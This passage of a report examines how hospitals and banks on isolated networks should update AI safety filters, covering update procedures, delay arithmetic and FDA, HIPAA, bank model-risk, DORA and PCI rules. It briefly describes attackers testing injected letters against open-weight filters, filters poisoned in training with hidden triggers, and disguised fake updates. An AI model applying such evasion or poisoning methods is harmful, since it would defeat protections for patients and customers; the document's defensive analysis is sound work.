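An outsider who sends the letter can't see what the assistant does with it, so isolation removes most of the feedback that attackers rely on. But attackers who guess which open-weight filter the hospital uses can test the letter on their own copy first. An isolated site should therefore face fewer new attacks than a public service, and later, but with an older filter.

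### From the vendor's build to the running filter

Industrial plants have long carried antivirus updates onto isolated networks by hand. DHS's *Recommended Practice* (2018), a guide from the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how to do this with removable media, a method informally known as "sneaker net". With a few additions for safety filters, the whole process looks like this:

1. The vendor builds the new version and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can then check that nobody has changed the files.
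2. The site's staff download the files to a dedicated machine with internet access. They confirm the source, scan the files for malware and check each file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.
3. They copy the files to a new disc, or to a drive that they have erased, reformatted and scanned, and lock it against further writing. Some sites use a one-way link instead, which is hardware that lets data in but not out.
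4. They load the files into a test environment, then scan the drive again in case the test machine has put something on it.
5. They run the acceptance test, which compares the new version with the installed one.
6. A named person approves the change and records it.
7. Staff back up the installed version, including its threshold and policy text. They install the new one on a less important system first, such as the assistant that writes appointment letters, and on the toxicology ward's assistant last.
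8. They watch for unusual behaviour and restore the old version if something goes wrong.

The checks in the second step matter because attackers have broken into update servers and replaced real updates with malware. DHS relies on hashes, and admits that an attacker who controls the vendor's website could replace the hash along with the file. A signature protects better, since the attacker would also need the vendor's secret key to forge one.

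Neither check shows whether the filter is sound. A vendor can unknowingly sign a filter that somebody poisoned during training, and a malware scanner won't find the trigger because it's hidden in the model's parameters. Some older model file formats can also run code when loaded, so a site should ask for a format that stores only data.

NIST, the US standards institute, also recommends encrypting portable drives and turning off Autorun, a Windows feature that can start a program as soon as someone plugs in a drive. The antivirus instructions in HelpSystems' *Updating Virus Definitions* allow only an administrator to run the update, so that nobody can disable the protection by deleting its files. A hospital should restrict its safety filter in the same way.

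Copying a 16 GB filter to a reasonably fast USB drive takes a few minutes. Most of the delay comes from testing and approval.

On a restricted network, one server can automatically pass updates to the next, which DHS calls daisy-chaining. This saves work, but busy staff may then skip the approval step, and automatic updates often have only a weak check for tampering.

Commercial products can add steps to an update. Microsoft encrypts parts of its offline AI containers, and the licence file works as the key. A new container may not start with an old licence, so Microsoft recommends downloading a new licence with each version. Staff then have to carry both across the air gap.

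Microsoft's documentation is unclear about whether customers can run its content filter offline. Microsoft explains how to apply for offline use of the content-safety containers, but its general list of containers that work offline omits them. A hospital should ask Microsoft for written confirmation before planning to use them. Even if offline use is available, the hospital may not qualify, because Microsoft limits it to organisations that have an enterprise agreement or equivalent and that it regards as strategic customers or partners.

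### Whether staff keep it up

DHS says the manual method takes more work than automatic updates but isn't prohibitively time-consuming. The specialists interviewed for SecurityWeek's *ICS-CERT Advice on AV Updates Solid, But Impractical* were less optimistic. Anton Shipulin of Kaspersky said the company often finds outdated malware signatures (the patterns an antivirus program looks for) when it assesses industrial networks. Rick Kaun of Verve, another security company, thought monthly updates were probably manageable, but weekly updates would be harder and daily ones harder still. He said very few organisations keep up a routine as strict as the one DHS describes.

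Both companies sell industrial security products, so they have an interest in making the manual routine look inadequate. But Shipulin was reporting what Kaspersky found at real sites, and DHS cited no evidence about how well plants follow its advice. A hospital would do better to choose an update interval its staff can keep to than one that looks good in a policy but lapses after three months.

### How long a new threat waits

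Suppose the vendor stops adding training data for a new version every T days, and the site has that version running d days later. A threat that the vendor learns about just before the cut-off waits d days for a fix. One that appears just after the cut-off has to wait for the next version, which takes d + T days. If threats are equally likely to appear on any day, the wait for the next cut-off averages T/2, so:

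average wait = d + T/2

longest wait = d + T

With an update every 30 days and a processing delay of 11 days, the average wait is 26 days and the longest is 41. If the vendor's build takes four of those 11 days and the vendor cuts it to 16 hours, as Sangfor did with its automated process, the average wait falls only to about 23 days. Keeping the four-day build but updating every two weeks would cut it to 18 days. The seven days of processing at the site are also worth shortening if much of that time is spent waiting for a committee to meet.

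The table keeps the 11-day delay and assumes that each update takes two days of staff time:

| Update interval | Average wait | Longest wait | Staff days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 14.5 days | 18 days | 104 |
| 30 days | 26 days | 41 days | 24 |
| 90 days | 56 days | 101 days | 8 |
| 180 days | 101 days | 191 days | 4 |

Going from quarterly to monthly updates takes 16 extra staff days a year and shortens the average wait by 30 days. Going from monthly to weekly takes another 80 staff days and shortens the wait by only 11.5 days, because the 11-day delay remains. Seven of those 11 days are spent at the site, so staff would also finish installing each weekly update just as the next one arrived.

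These figures assume that the vendor learns of a threat immediately. If the vendor takes three weeks to notice, every wait is three weeks longer. They also assume that staff collect each version when it comes out. If the vendor releases monthly and staff collect monthly on an unrelated date, a finished version can sit on the vendor's server for up to 30 days. That adds 15 days on average, which a site can avoid without collecting more often by matching its schedule to the vendor's.

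An isolated site has some extra time to update its filters because new tricks take a while to reach it. Suppose a trick reaches the hospital 20 days after its first use elsewhere. With monthly updates, the fix arrives before the trick in 30% of cases, and the 20-day delay cuts the hospital's average time at risk from 26 days to about seven. If tricks usually took six weeks to arrive, monthly updates would nearly always come first. Nobody seems to have measured this delay, and it could be zero for an insider who develops a new attack at home.

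### What antivirus rules require

Antivirus software offers the nearest precedent for a required update interval. The main US government catalogue of security controls has a rule on malware protection, which CSF Tools' *SI-3* reproduces. More specific rules come from the American military's configuration guides, as given by STIGViewer (2026) and Tenable's *CCI 001240*, and from NERC's power-grid standard:

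| Rule | What it covers | Required interval |
|---|---|---|
| SI-3 | Malware protection | As new releases become available |
| US military guides | Antivirus on Windows and Ubuntu | At most 7 days |
| CIP-007-6, signatures | Malware signatures on the power grid | No number, but operators need a process for testing and installing |
| CIP-007-6, patches | Security patches on the power grid | Check every 35 days, then act within 35 days |

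None of these intervals is specific to isolated networks. The military guide for Microsoft Defender limits the age of virus definitions to seven days, which is stricter than requiring an update every seven days. If the age counts from the vendor's release, definitions installed after a delay of d days and replaced every T days reach an age of d + T days. A site that needs two days to process an update would have to install one every five days, and a site with an 11-day delay could never comply.

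The power-grid rule for patches allows much more time. An operator who used both periods in full would act up to 70 days after a patch came out, and 52.5 days after on average. The operator may then write a dated plan for reducing the risk instead of installing the patch, and the standard doesn't limit how long the plan can take. NERC accepts this because patching a running power system can be riskier than leaving the flaw in place. The details may change, since regulators approved eleven new standards in the same series in March 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The new standards take effect in April 2028.

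IEC TR 62443-2-3, a technical report on industrial patching from the international electrical standards body (IEC, 2015), recommends a common format for plants and their suppliers to exchange information about patches. A similar format would help with safety filters. If every vendor listed the attacks and topics that a new version covers, an isolated site could decide whether to transfer it early.

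The seven-day limit is a poor guide for AI filters. Antivirus companies may publish new definitions daily or more often, so a week-old definition file has missed several updates. Filter vendors release new models much less often. In the ten-month jailbreak test, updating weekly also worked only slightly better than updating every two months, as long as people labelled the new prompts.

### What vendors of AI filters state

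Neither Microsoft nor Google appears to publish an update interval for the safety filter in its disconnected products. Microsoft supports the current and previous major versions of its offline containers, but model updates arrive as minor versions, so this rule doesn't limit how old the filter's model can be. Lakera says air-gapped customers can export its containers and load them offline, but its public documentation gives no update interval either.

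Google's air-gapped cloud comes closest to setting a deadline. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the platform offers the Gemini model with built-in tools for detecting harmful content. Under Google Cloud's *Software support and deprecation policy*, operators must install each minor version of the platform within 60 days of its release, and within 120 days at the latest. They must install patches as soon as possible. The policy doesn't specify whether a new filter model counts as a patch or as part of a minor version, so the deadline for one could be from days to four months. Operators who fall behind can skip patches but must install every minor version in order.

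Google's hosted filter, Model Armor, has a more detailed schedule. Google Cloud's *Set the filter version* describes a "Latest" version, which changes often to counter new threats, and a default "Stable" version. When a new version becomes Stable, the old one remains available for 90 days. Google promotes a version to Stable after testing, steady daily use and few customer complaints, or sooner if there is a critical threat.

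Even connected customers can therefore have a fairly old filter. Google released version 3 in May 2026, and the retirement dates of the earlier versions imply that it became the default around 18 September, nearly four months later. In some American regions it replaced a version from January 2025. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists a 12 November update that improved the detection of jailbreaks and of instructions hidden in documents, but it applied to version 4, which was still the Latest version. The last listed change to version 3 was on 20 July, so in early December customers on the default setting were using a filter with no listed changes in four and a half months.

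A site gains nothing by checking for updates more often than its vendor releases them. The detection updates listed for Model Armor between May and November came 28 to 60 days apart. Lakera released a stable version for self-hosted customers on 12 February 2026, and the next two followed after 14 and 18 days. All three included changes to detection models, and the 26 February version also reduced false alarms in the audio filter, according to Lakera. For most isolated sites, collecting every second or third release of a product updated this often would be more realistic than collecting each one.

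CalypsoAI's *Release notes* (2025) describes an on-premises release that collected 16 days of changes to the company's filtering and testing products. The release also included a "January attack pack" for the tool that customers use to attack their own AI systems. If a vendor labeled each attack in such packs with the date it was first used, an isolated site could import the packs to test its installed filter, even in months when it didn't install a new filter.

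### Fixed dates and urgent updates

A fixed schedule works even when nobody at the site has heard of a new threat. Updating only after some event saves work, but the site has to find out about the event. Score monitoring isn't reliable for this because new attacks are usually too rare to change the overall pattern of scores. Somebody with an internet-connected computer therefore has to read the vendor's warnings, and the vendor has to send them.

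The site chooses or knows in advance when the main model will be replaced, a policy will change or a new department will start using the assistant, so staff can test the filter before each change instead of waiting for the next scheduled update.

An urgent update removes T/2 from the average wait, leaving only the time the vendor takes to notice the threat and the processing delay. A small fix, such as a text rule of the kind Google uses for urgent threats, can also shorten the processing delay. A site could import such a rule and test it against stored harmless prompts in an afternoon. The full model can follow on the normal schedule.

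Combining quarterly updates with urgent rules could take less staff time than monthly updates. In the example above, quarterly updates take eight staff days a year. Four urgent rules at half a day each would bring the total to ten, compared with 24 for monthly updates. The fixes for those four threats would arrive within days of the vendor's warning, but fixes for other threats could still take up to 101 days. This plan depends on the vendor's judgement about what is urgent, so a site whose vendor sends no warnings should update monthly if it can.

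Attackers can also disguise a fake update as an urgent fix that staff must install today. Staff should therefore never skip the signature check, even when they shorten the rest of the process.

### Fast installation or more testing

Each extra day of testing delays every fix in that version by a day. But a bad version can start blocking legitimate questions across a hospital within minutes of installation. For industrial systems, MITRE's *Antivirus/Antimalware* (2019) puts avoiding disruption first. It recommends testing antivirus products in a representative environment before live use and keeping them off equipment involved in critical or real-time operations.

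NERC's guidance is more flexible and fits a hospital better. It suggests that workstations where people plug in portable drives may benefit from the latest signatures with minimal testing, while systems that a false alarm could disrupt need thorough tests first. A hospital could quickly update the filter that checks incoming documents, since a false alarm there only delays a letter until someone reads it. The filter on a ward's clinical assistant should get the full acceptance test, because a false alarm there could keep a nurse from getting information about an overdose.

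A site can also run the new version alongside the old one for a week, recording what the new one would have blocked while the old one still makes the decisions. SI-3 gives similar advice for industrial systems, suggesting that malware tools notify staff instead of quarantining files. The trial shows how many false alarms to expect from real work, but it delays the new version's protection by a week, so it makes little sense for an urgent fix.

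Hospitals and banks should go further than antivirus practice and test whether each filter update catches attacks. For antivirus updates, NERC tells operators to check only that the update does no harm to the system. It doesn't expect them to test malware detection, which would mean bringing malware onto the network. Attack prompts are only text, so staff can safely run thousands of them through a filter on a test machine with no main model attached. Without that test, a site could install a version that blocks no more harmless prompts than the old one but misses attacks the old one caught.

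## What healthcare regulators expect

The rules for a hospital's safety filter depend on what the filter protects. US law generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the definition includes a device's components. A filter built into software that recommends drug doses is therefore probably part of a medical device, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. If an assistant only writes appointment letters, its filter probably isn't part of a medical device, and the hospital's main duties then come from privacy law.

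Both products could contain the same guard model. A hospital that opens its letter-writing assistant to the toxicology ward should find out whether the new use makes the assistant a medical device before nurses rely on it for doses.

### Approving changes in advance

A device manufacturer must normally file a new submission with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Reviews often take months, so a company that retrained its filter every month would have several newer versions waiting by the time the FDA cleared the first.

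A predetermined change control plan avoids this. The manufacturer submits the plan along with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which followed a final version from December 2024. The guidance isn't binding, but the FDA's power to approve such plans comes from a law that Congress passed in 2022. A plan has three parts:

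- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes, how often the manufacturer expects to make them, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every site gets the same version.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, with pass marks set in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

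The FDA doesn't set an update interval. In the 2024 version, it accepts anything from continuous updates to updates once a year or less often, and asks the manufacturer to state how often it expects to make them.

A plan also doesn't guarantee updates. FDA staff described plans as fully optional in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), and a manufacturer that has one can choose not to make the changes in it. A hospital that wants monthly filter updates therefore has to require them in its contract.

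### A monthly filter update

Suppose a company sells a ward assistant that recommends drug doses. Its built-in guard model screens nurses' questions and referral letters, catching 95% of attacks and blocking 1% of harmless questions. The company wants to retrain this filter every month on new attacks and send the same version to every hospital. Its protocol could work like this:

1. Staff collect new attacks and ordinary clinical questions from several hospitals. They set some aside for testing before anyone starts training.
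2. They retrain the same type of model on the rest. Here the calendar triggers retraining, but the FDA also mentions triggers such as a certain amount of new data or observed drift.
3. They compare the new version with both the original filter and the last updated one.
4. If it passes, they update the device's labelling, tell hospitals what has changed and send out the new version. They keep the old one in case they need to go back.

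Comparing each version with the original prevents the gradual decline that Sangfor's release rule would allow. If the company accepted a total loss in detection of up to three percentage points, a filter that lost one point every month would fail the comparison in the fourth month.

The FDA's own example of a patient monitor shows how strict the test can be. The manufacturer wants fewer false alarms, and it has to show statistically that the monitor's sensitivity is still within a set margin of the original. For a filter that originally caught 95% of attacks, with a margin of three points, the number of test attacks needed is roughly:

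n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.03² ≈ 326

This gives a new version an 80% chance of passing if it is as good as the old one, but only a 5% chance if it is three points worse. The hospital acceptance test described earlier is easier to pass, because it rejects a new version only on good evidence that it is worse. With only 50 attacks, an equally good version would usually pass the hospital's test and fail the company's.

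The company also can't keep using the same 326 attacks. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will avoid learning too much about a test set they reuse. Training on last month's test errors, as HaloGuard's makers did with benchmark errors, could raise the score without making the filter better at catching new attacks. A monthly schedule therefore needs a steady supply of new test attacks, which would be hard to get for a company with only a few hospital customers.

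The next table shows how the FDA's approach applies to changes the company might want to make, assuming each one could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

| Change | New submission needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new text attacks, with all tests passed | No | The plan covers the change and its tests |
| A different threshold at one hospital | No, if the plan covers it | The plan can allow changes for stated local conditions |
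| Support for a newer operating system | No, if the plan covers it | The plan can include compatibility changes |
| Using a language model instead of clinicians to label the test questions | Yes | The company didn't follow its protocol |
| Screening medical images as well as text | Yes | The plan covers only text |
| Advertising that the filter also identifies patients at risk of suicide | Yes | This is a new medical claim |
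| Opening the assistant to patients | Yes | The plan didn't consider the risks to these users |

The last four rows follow hypothetical cases in the 2024 guidance. In one, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. Its plan listed the retraining, but the company has to use a different standard for the correct answers, so it needs a new submission.

If a new version fails its tests, the company records the failure and doesn't release that version. The company can repeat the test if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan, as the regulatory adviser Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change*. If a company departs from its plan without permission, the FDA can seek to have the device seized or get a court order against the company.

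Urgent fixes need planning too. A text rule that blocks a new jailbreak is quick to write, but it could also block a nurse's question about an overdose. If the rule could significantly affect safety and the plan doesn't cover it, the company may need a new submission when the fix is urgent. It would be sensible to include urgent rules in the original plan, along with a short test on harmless clinical questions.

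A filter that retrains itself would be harder to get approved. The FDA says it will consider automatic updates, but recognises they add complexity and encourages manufacturers to discuss them before submitting a plan. It also suggests "guardrails", or limits on what an automatic update may change. The 2024 guidance doesn't mention safety filters, so the FDA could treat one differently from this example.

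### Security patches and the end of support

The FDA's cybersecurity rules may apply even to a device that a hospital never connects to the internet. A 2022 law sets security requirements for devices that can connect to the internet, and in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA includes any device with a USB, Ethernet or serial port that could be used to connect. The law would probably cover a ward assistant on an air-gapped server if the assistant met the law's other conditions.

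The law requires manufacturers to provide patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a "reasonably justified regular cycle". Critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks need a patch as soon as possible, outside that cycle. The law doesn't give a number of days. The FDA expects the cycle to depend mainly on risk, so a surgical robot would usually need a shorter one than a thermometer. It also recommends regular security testing after release, for example once a year.

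It is unclear whether a jailbreak that gets past the filter counts as a vulnerability under this law. The FDA describes a patch as a change to the device's code that addresses a cyber risk, but retraining a filter changes its parameters and may not change the code. A missed prompt injection that lets someone change a drug summary looks more like a security problem than a rude answer the filter failed to block. A hospital should ask the manufacturer which kinds of missed attack it will treat as vulnerabilities.

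Several of the FDA's other recommendations would help isolated sites. Manufacturers should plan for how quickly they can write a patch and get it onto devices. They should assess a vulnerability in every version still in use, since hospitals that update late may face different risks. If a manufacturer knows when support will end, it can put the date in the labelling. It should also have a process for transferring the remaining risk to users. A hospital using a safety filter would need to know when retraining will stop, which could be years before the company stops fixing ordinary software bugs.

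### Measuring a device after installation

Hospitals have already seen a clinical model behave very differently when conditions changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) examined a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% when the pandemic began. The University of Michigan's health system, one of those studied, switched the alerts off in April 2020 because there were too many.

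The study didn't measure how many alerts were correct, and some of the increase may have come from patients being sicker. It therefore shows a large change in the model's output, but gives only indirect evidence that accuracy fell. Staff could still see the change by counting alerts, without any new labels. A hospital can likewise count blocked prompts to notice a rise in false alarms.

In its *Request For Public Comment*, which closed on 1 December 2025, the FDA asked how hospitals and manufacturers measure AI devices in real use, what prompts them to look more closely, and how they respond when performance falls. It noted that static benchmarks can't predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The FDA said the request was not guidance, and it set no monitoring interval.

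No monitoring rule seems to have come out of it yet. In August 2026, the FDA again asked about monitoring after sale, in a discussion paper on generative AI devices. The paper received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Under that approach, a filter on an assistant that can order drugs would presumably need stronger evidence than one on an assistant that answers general questions. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the approach but wants the FDA to leave out software that isn't legally a device.

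The FDA may issue more guidance on AI. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*), and an FDA agenda lists the final version among its B-list priorities. AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

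The FDA has also contracted the patient-safety organisation ECRI to develop a monitoring system for the agency, according to Yesil (2026) in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*. More than 1,600 authorised AI devices are on the market, and regulators have had no central way to track how they perform in hospitals. Such a system could detect a filter that blocks too many questions at many hospitals, but it could not detect attacks that no hospital notices.

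### Devices in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, an independent certifier called a notified body checks most higher-risk devices. The manufacturer needs the notified body's approval for changes to a certified device that could affect its safety, performance or conditions of use. A company that wants to retrain a filter every month should therefore agree with its notified body beforehand which updates need approval. The EU AI Act has separate rules on changes to AI systems.

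The regulation does require manufacturers to update their safety reports at least once a year for the two highest-risk classes and at least every two years for the class below. These deadlines are for reviewing evidence, so a manufacturer could meet them without ever updating its filter. Still, a hospital could ask for the filter's miss rate and false alarm rate each time the manufacturer prepares a report. The European Commission proposed changes to the regulation in December 2025, so manufacturers should check which version applies before settling on a plan.

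### General hospital assistants

The HIPAA Security Rule requires US hospitals to protect electronic health information. It covers a hospital AI assistant that handles patient records, even if the assistant isn't a medical device. The long-standing version of the rule requires a security risk analysis, periodic evaluations, and procedures to guard against, detect and report malicious software, but it doesn't set a number of days or months for any of these.

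The HIPAA Security Rule's provision on malicious software fits safety filters poorly, because the rule defines malicious software as software designed to damage or disrupt a system, such as a virus, and a jailbreak is only text. The duty to analyse risks is a better reason to keep a filter current. If an injected instruction can expose or alter a patient's record, the hospital should include that risk in its analysis. The rule also calls for a new evaluation when operations or the environment change, which could include replacing the main model or opening the assistant to another department.

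The US health department proposed much stricter requirements in January 2025. Hospitals would have 15 days to install patches for critical risks and 30 days for high risks. At least once a year, they would have to review their risk analysis and run a penetration test, in which experts try to break in. They would also have to scan for vulnerabilities every six months. These requirements become binding only if a final rule adopts them, so a hospital should check the proposal's status before relying on the older, looser wording.

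A hospital that brings in files only once a month would have difficulty meeting the 15-day limit. If patches came out on random days and the hospital took seven days to process each one, it would miss the limit for about 73% of them, so it would need a separate route for urgent patches. The proposal was about security flaws in general, so it would not clearly require a hospital to install a retrained filter within 15 days.

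In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It recommends that hospitals keep monitoring AI tools after installing them, and monitor the riskier ones more closely. For example, a hospital could test the filter on its clinical assistant every month and the one on its letter-writing assistant every quarter, and retest each filter whenever its assistant changes.

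## What financial regulators expect

Unlike a medical device maker, a bank can usually change a safety filter without asking its supervisor first, but it may later have to show that it tested the change and monitored the results. Model risk rules treat the filter as a statistical tool that can be wrong, and technology rules treat it as software that the bank has to maintain. Neither set of rules seems to specify how often AI safety filters must be updated.

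### The new American guidance

American banks used to manage their models under SR 11-7, a 2011 text. On 17 April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced it with joint guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. They also withdrew several related documents, including an examiners' booklet on model risk, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Bank policies and vendor questionnaires that still cite SR 11-7 are therefore out of date.

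The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. This leaves the status of guard models unclear. A small classifier such as Meta's Prompt Guard outputs only a score, so it fits the guidance's definition of a model, which is roughly a complex method that uses statistical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Llama Guard does a similar job, but it is a language model that generates the word "safe" or "unsafe". The guidance doesn't define generative AI, so a bank could argue that Llama Guard is covered or that it is excluded. A list of forbidden text patterns is outside the guidance because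 it follows fixed rules.

The guidance leaves the controls for excluded tools to each bank's risk management. A bank would do best to hold all its filters to the same standard. Otherwise it could end up testing a new guard model less carefully than the classifier it replaced.

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the regulators were right to drop a framework that didn't fit generative AI but wrong not to replace it. It predicts that examiners will keep asking questions anyway.

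The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, filled part of the gap in November 2026 by publishing a framework for examiners that covers generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence" (OCC, 2026). The framework's 16 components include testing, performance monitoring, cybersecurity and vendor risk. Newsroom America describes it as a resource for examiners, not new expectations for banks, but a bank can use it to prepare for an examination.

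The framework suggests classifying AI systems by the harm a failure could cause, not by how advanced they are. For example, a simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. A bank that uses the same filter on both should therefore test and update the payment agent's filter first.

More guidance may follow. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published AI questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). The federal regulators also plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI models, including generative ones (KPMG, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

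### Managing a guard model like other bank models

Suppose a bank's staff use an assistant to answer questions about customer accounts, and an open-weight guard model on the same server acts as its safety filter. To follow the new guidance, the bank would start by adding the filter to its model inventory. A useful entry would give the filter's version, release date, installation date, threshold and policy text, along with the main model it works with, every assistant it protects, and the person responsible. Under the guidance, the bank would also consider risks that several models share. For example, one new jailbreak could get past the filter on every assistant that uses it.

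Someone independent of the people who chose the filter should then validate it by checking that it works as expected and finding its limits. Validators usually start with a model's design and data, but an outsider can rarely see all of a guard model's training data. The guidance says that comparing a model with others may be more practical, so the validator could run several guard models on the same prompts.

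The guidance also mentions "out-of-time testing", which is testing a model on data from a different period than its training data. For a safety filter, this would mean testing it on attacks that appeared after its release, much like the time-ordered malware tests.

Another part of validation, outcomes analysis, compares a model's outputs with what happened. This works well for a credit model because the bank eventually learns who repaid their loans. A safety filter's logs don't show which of the allowed prompts were attacks, so the bank would need attack prompts from outside sources to measure how often the filter misses them.

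After installation, the bank monitors the filter against limits it has set in advance. It might investigate if the miss rate on new attacks passes 5%, or if one department's share of blocked prompts doubles. The guidance says a model that no longer performs as expected may need adjustment, redevelopment or an "overlay", a correction applied to the model's output. For a filter, an overlay could be a text rule or a second guard model that the bank uses until the vendor's update arrives.

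The guidance sets no schedule for validation or monitoring. *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* also says that community banks don't have to validate models every year, and that examiners won't criticise them solely for how often they validate if their approach suits their risks. A bank that imports new attacks every quarter could reasonably report the miss rate quarterly too, but it can count blocked prompts every week with almost no effort.

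Vendor models need validation and monitoring too, even when the vendor keeps its code and data secret. A bank that customises a model, for example by choosing its own threshold, should record and justify the choice.

### Britain's model risk principles

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) sets out five principles for managing model risk in Britain. It applies only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, as the regulator's *PS6/23* (2023) confirms. The regulator has updated the statement, and since 16 April 2026 it has also expected these banks to assess how they manage stress-test models against SS1/23, according to its *LIAF01/26* (2026).

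SS1/23 covers guard models more clearly than the American guidance does. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so a guard model's "unsafe" label counts just as a number would, and it doesn't exclude generative AI. Banks sort their models into tiers by risk, and the tier helps determine how thoroughly and how often they validate each one.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, has made no new rules for AI. Its existing rules apply, and it has indicated that it will publish guidance on good and bad practice at the end of 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

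### Singapore's new guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and the controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from October 2028. Most of what matters for a safety filter is in the life-cycle controls, so banks have almost two years to prepare.

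MAS's November 2025 draft guidelines called for independent reviews before deployment, continuing monitoring of all deployed AI, and controls over changes to it, according to Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*. The draft also asked for contingency plans for high-risk uses.

A bank can't pass responsibility to the filter's vendor. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions are accountable for the AI in their services, even when someone else developed or operates it. Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on whether AI agents need additional guidance.

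The Association of Banks in Singapore's voluntary *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025), to which ten banks contributed, discusses safety filters directly. It recommends checking prompts before they reach the main model and answers before they reach the user. It also recommends testing the system with simulated attacks before deployment and periodically afterwards, but doesn't specify how often.

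The handbook rates filtering as one of the easier protections to implement. That seems right for installing a filter but not for keeping it current. The handbook's six controls for filters cover setup and testing, but not retraining. For banks that fine-tune their main model, it advises comparing each new version with the old one before accepting it, and the same advice makes sense for filters.

### The EU's law on digital resilience

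The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Unlike the American, British and Singaporean texts, it is binding law. It covers a firm's information systems in general and does not exempt those disconnected from the internet.

DORA requires firms to have documented policies for patches and updates, and to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their systems, including software and "security parameters". A retrained filter is a software change, and a new threshold could well count as a change to a security parameter, so a bank should keep a record of both.

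A more detailed EU regulation from 2024 requires firms to set their own deadlines for installing patches and updates, and to have a procedure for when they can't meet them. A bank could give itself 30 days for ordinary filter updates and three days for urgent rules, but it would have to explain any missed deadline.

DORA requires all but the very smallest firms to test systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. Under the 2024 regulation, they must also scan those systems for vulnerabilities at least weekly. Neither rule ensures that anyone will notice an outdated safety filter, because a vulnerability scanner looks for known software flaws, and a filter can miss new jailbreaks without having any such flaw. The bank could include recent attacks in the yearly test. Larger firms chosen by their regulators must also let experts imitate real attackers at least every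 three years, and the bank could ask those experts to attack the assistant too.

DORA's rules on outside suppliers depend on a contract. If a vendor supplies a filter and regular updates under a subscription, the bank probably has to list the subscription in its register of technology suppliers. The contract must describe the service and its quality, and require the vendor to help when an incident affects the service. A bank that downloads a free guard model from a public website has no supplier bound by these terms, but it is still responsible for the system that uses the model.

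### A payment rule that requires updates

Companies that handle payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. The card networks created the standard, and they and their partner banks enforce it through contracts rather than by law. Version 4.0.1 requires anti-malware tools to be "kept current via automatic updates". It recommends installing updates as soon as possible after release but doesn't specify a number of days.

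The standard lets a company download updates to a central server and test them there before sending them to other machines. An air-gapped site could similarly carry each update to an internal server that distributes it automatically. Because a person still has to make the first transfer, the site should ask its assessor whether this process counts as automatic.

If it doesn't, the site has two other options. If a genuine technical or business constraint stands in the way, it can use a compensating control, which is a different protection that is at least as strong. Or, if it has a formal assessment instead of assessing itself, it can design its own method and show that this achieves the rule's purpose of detecting and dealing with the latest malware threats.

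The rule applies to malware, so it doesn't require a bank to update a jailbreak filter. Still, a bank could apply the rule's purpose in its own policy by requiring each filter to catch the latest known attacks. Staff would then have to test the filter on recent attacks, even in months without an update.

The standard sets a separate one-month deadline for critical security patches. A site that collects patches monthly and takes seven days to process them, as in the hospital example, would miss a 30-day limit for about 23% of them, so it would need to collect critical patches sooner.

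| Text | Does it bind? | Dates or intervals |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, United States | No | None |
| SS1/23, Britain | No, but supervisors expect covered banks to follow it | Validation frequency depends on the model's risk |
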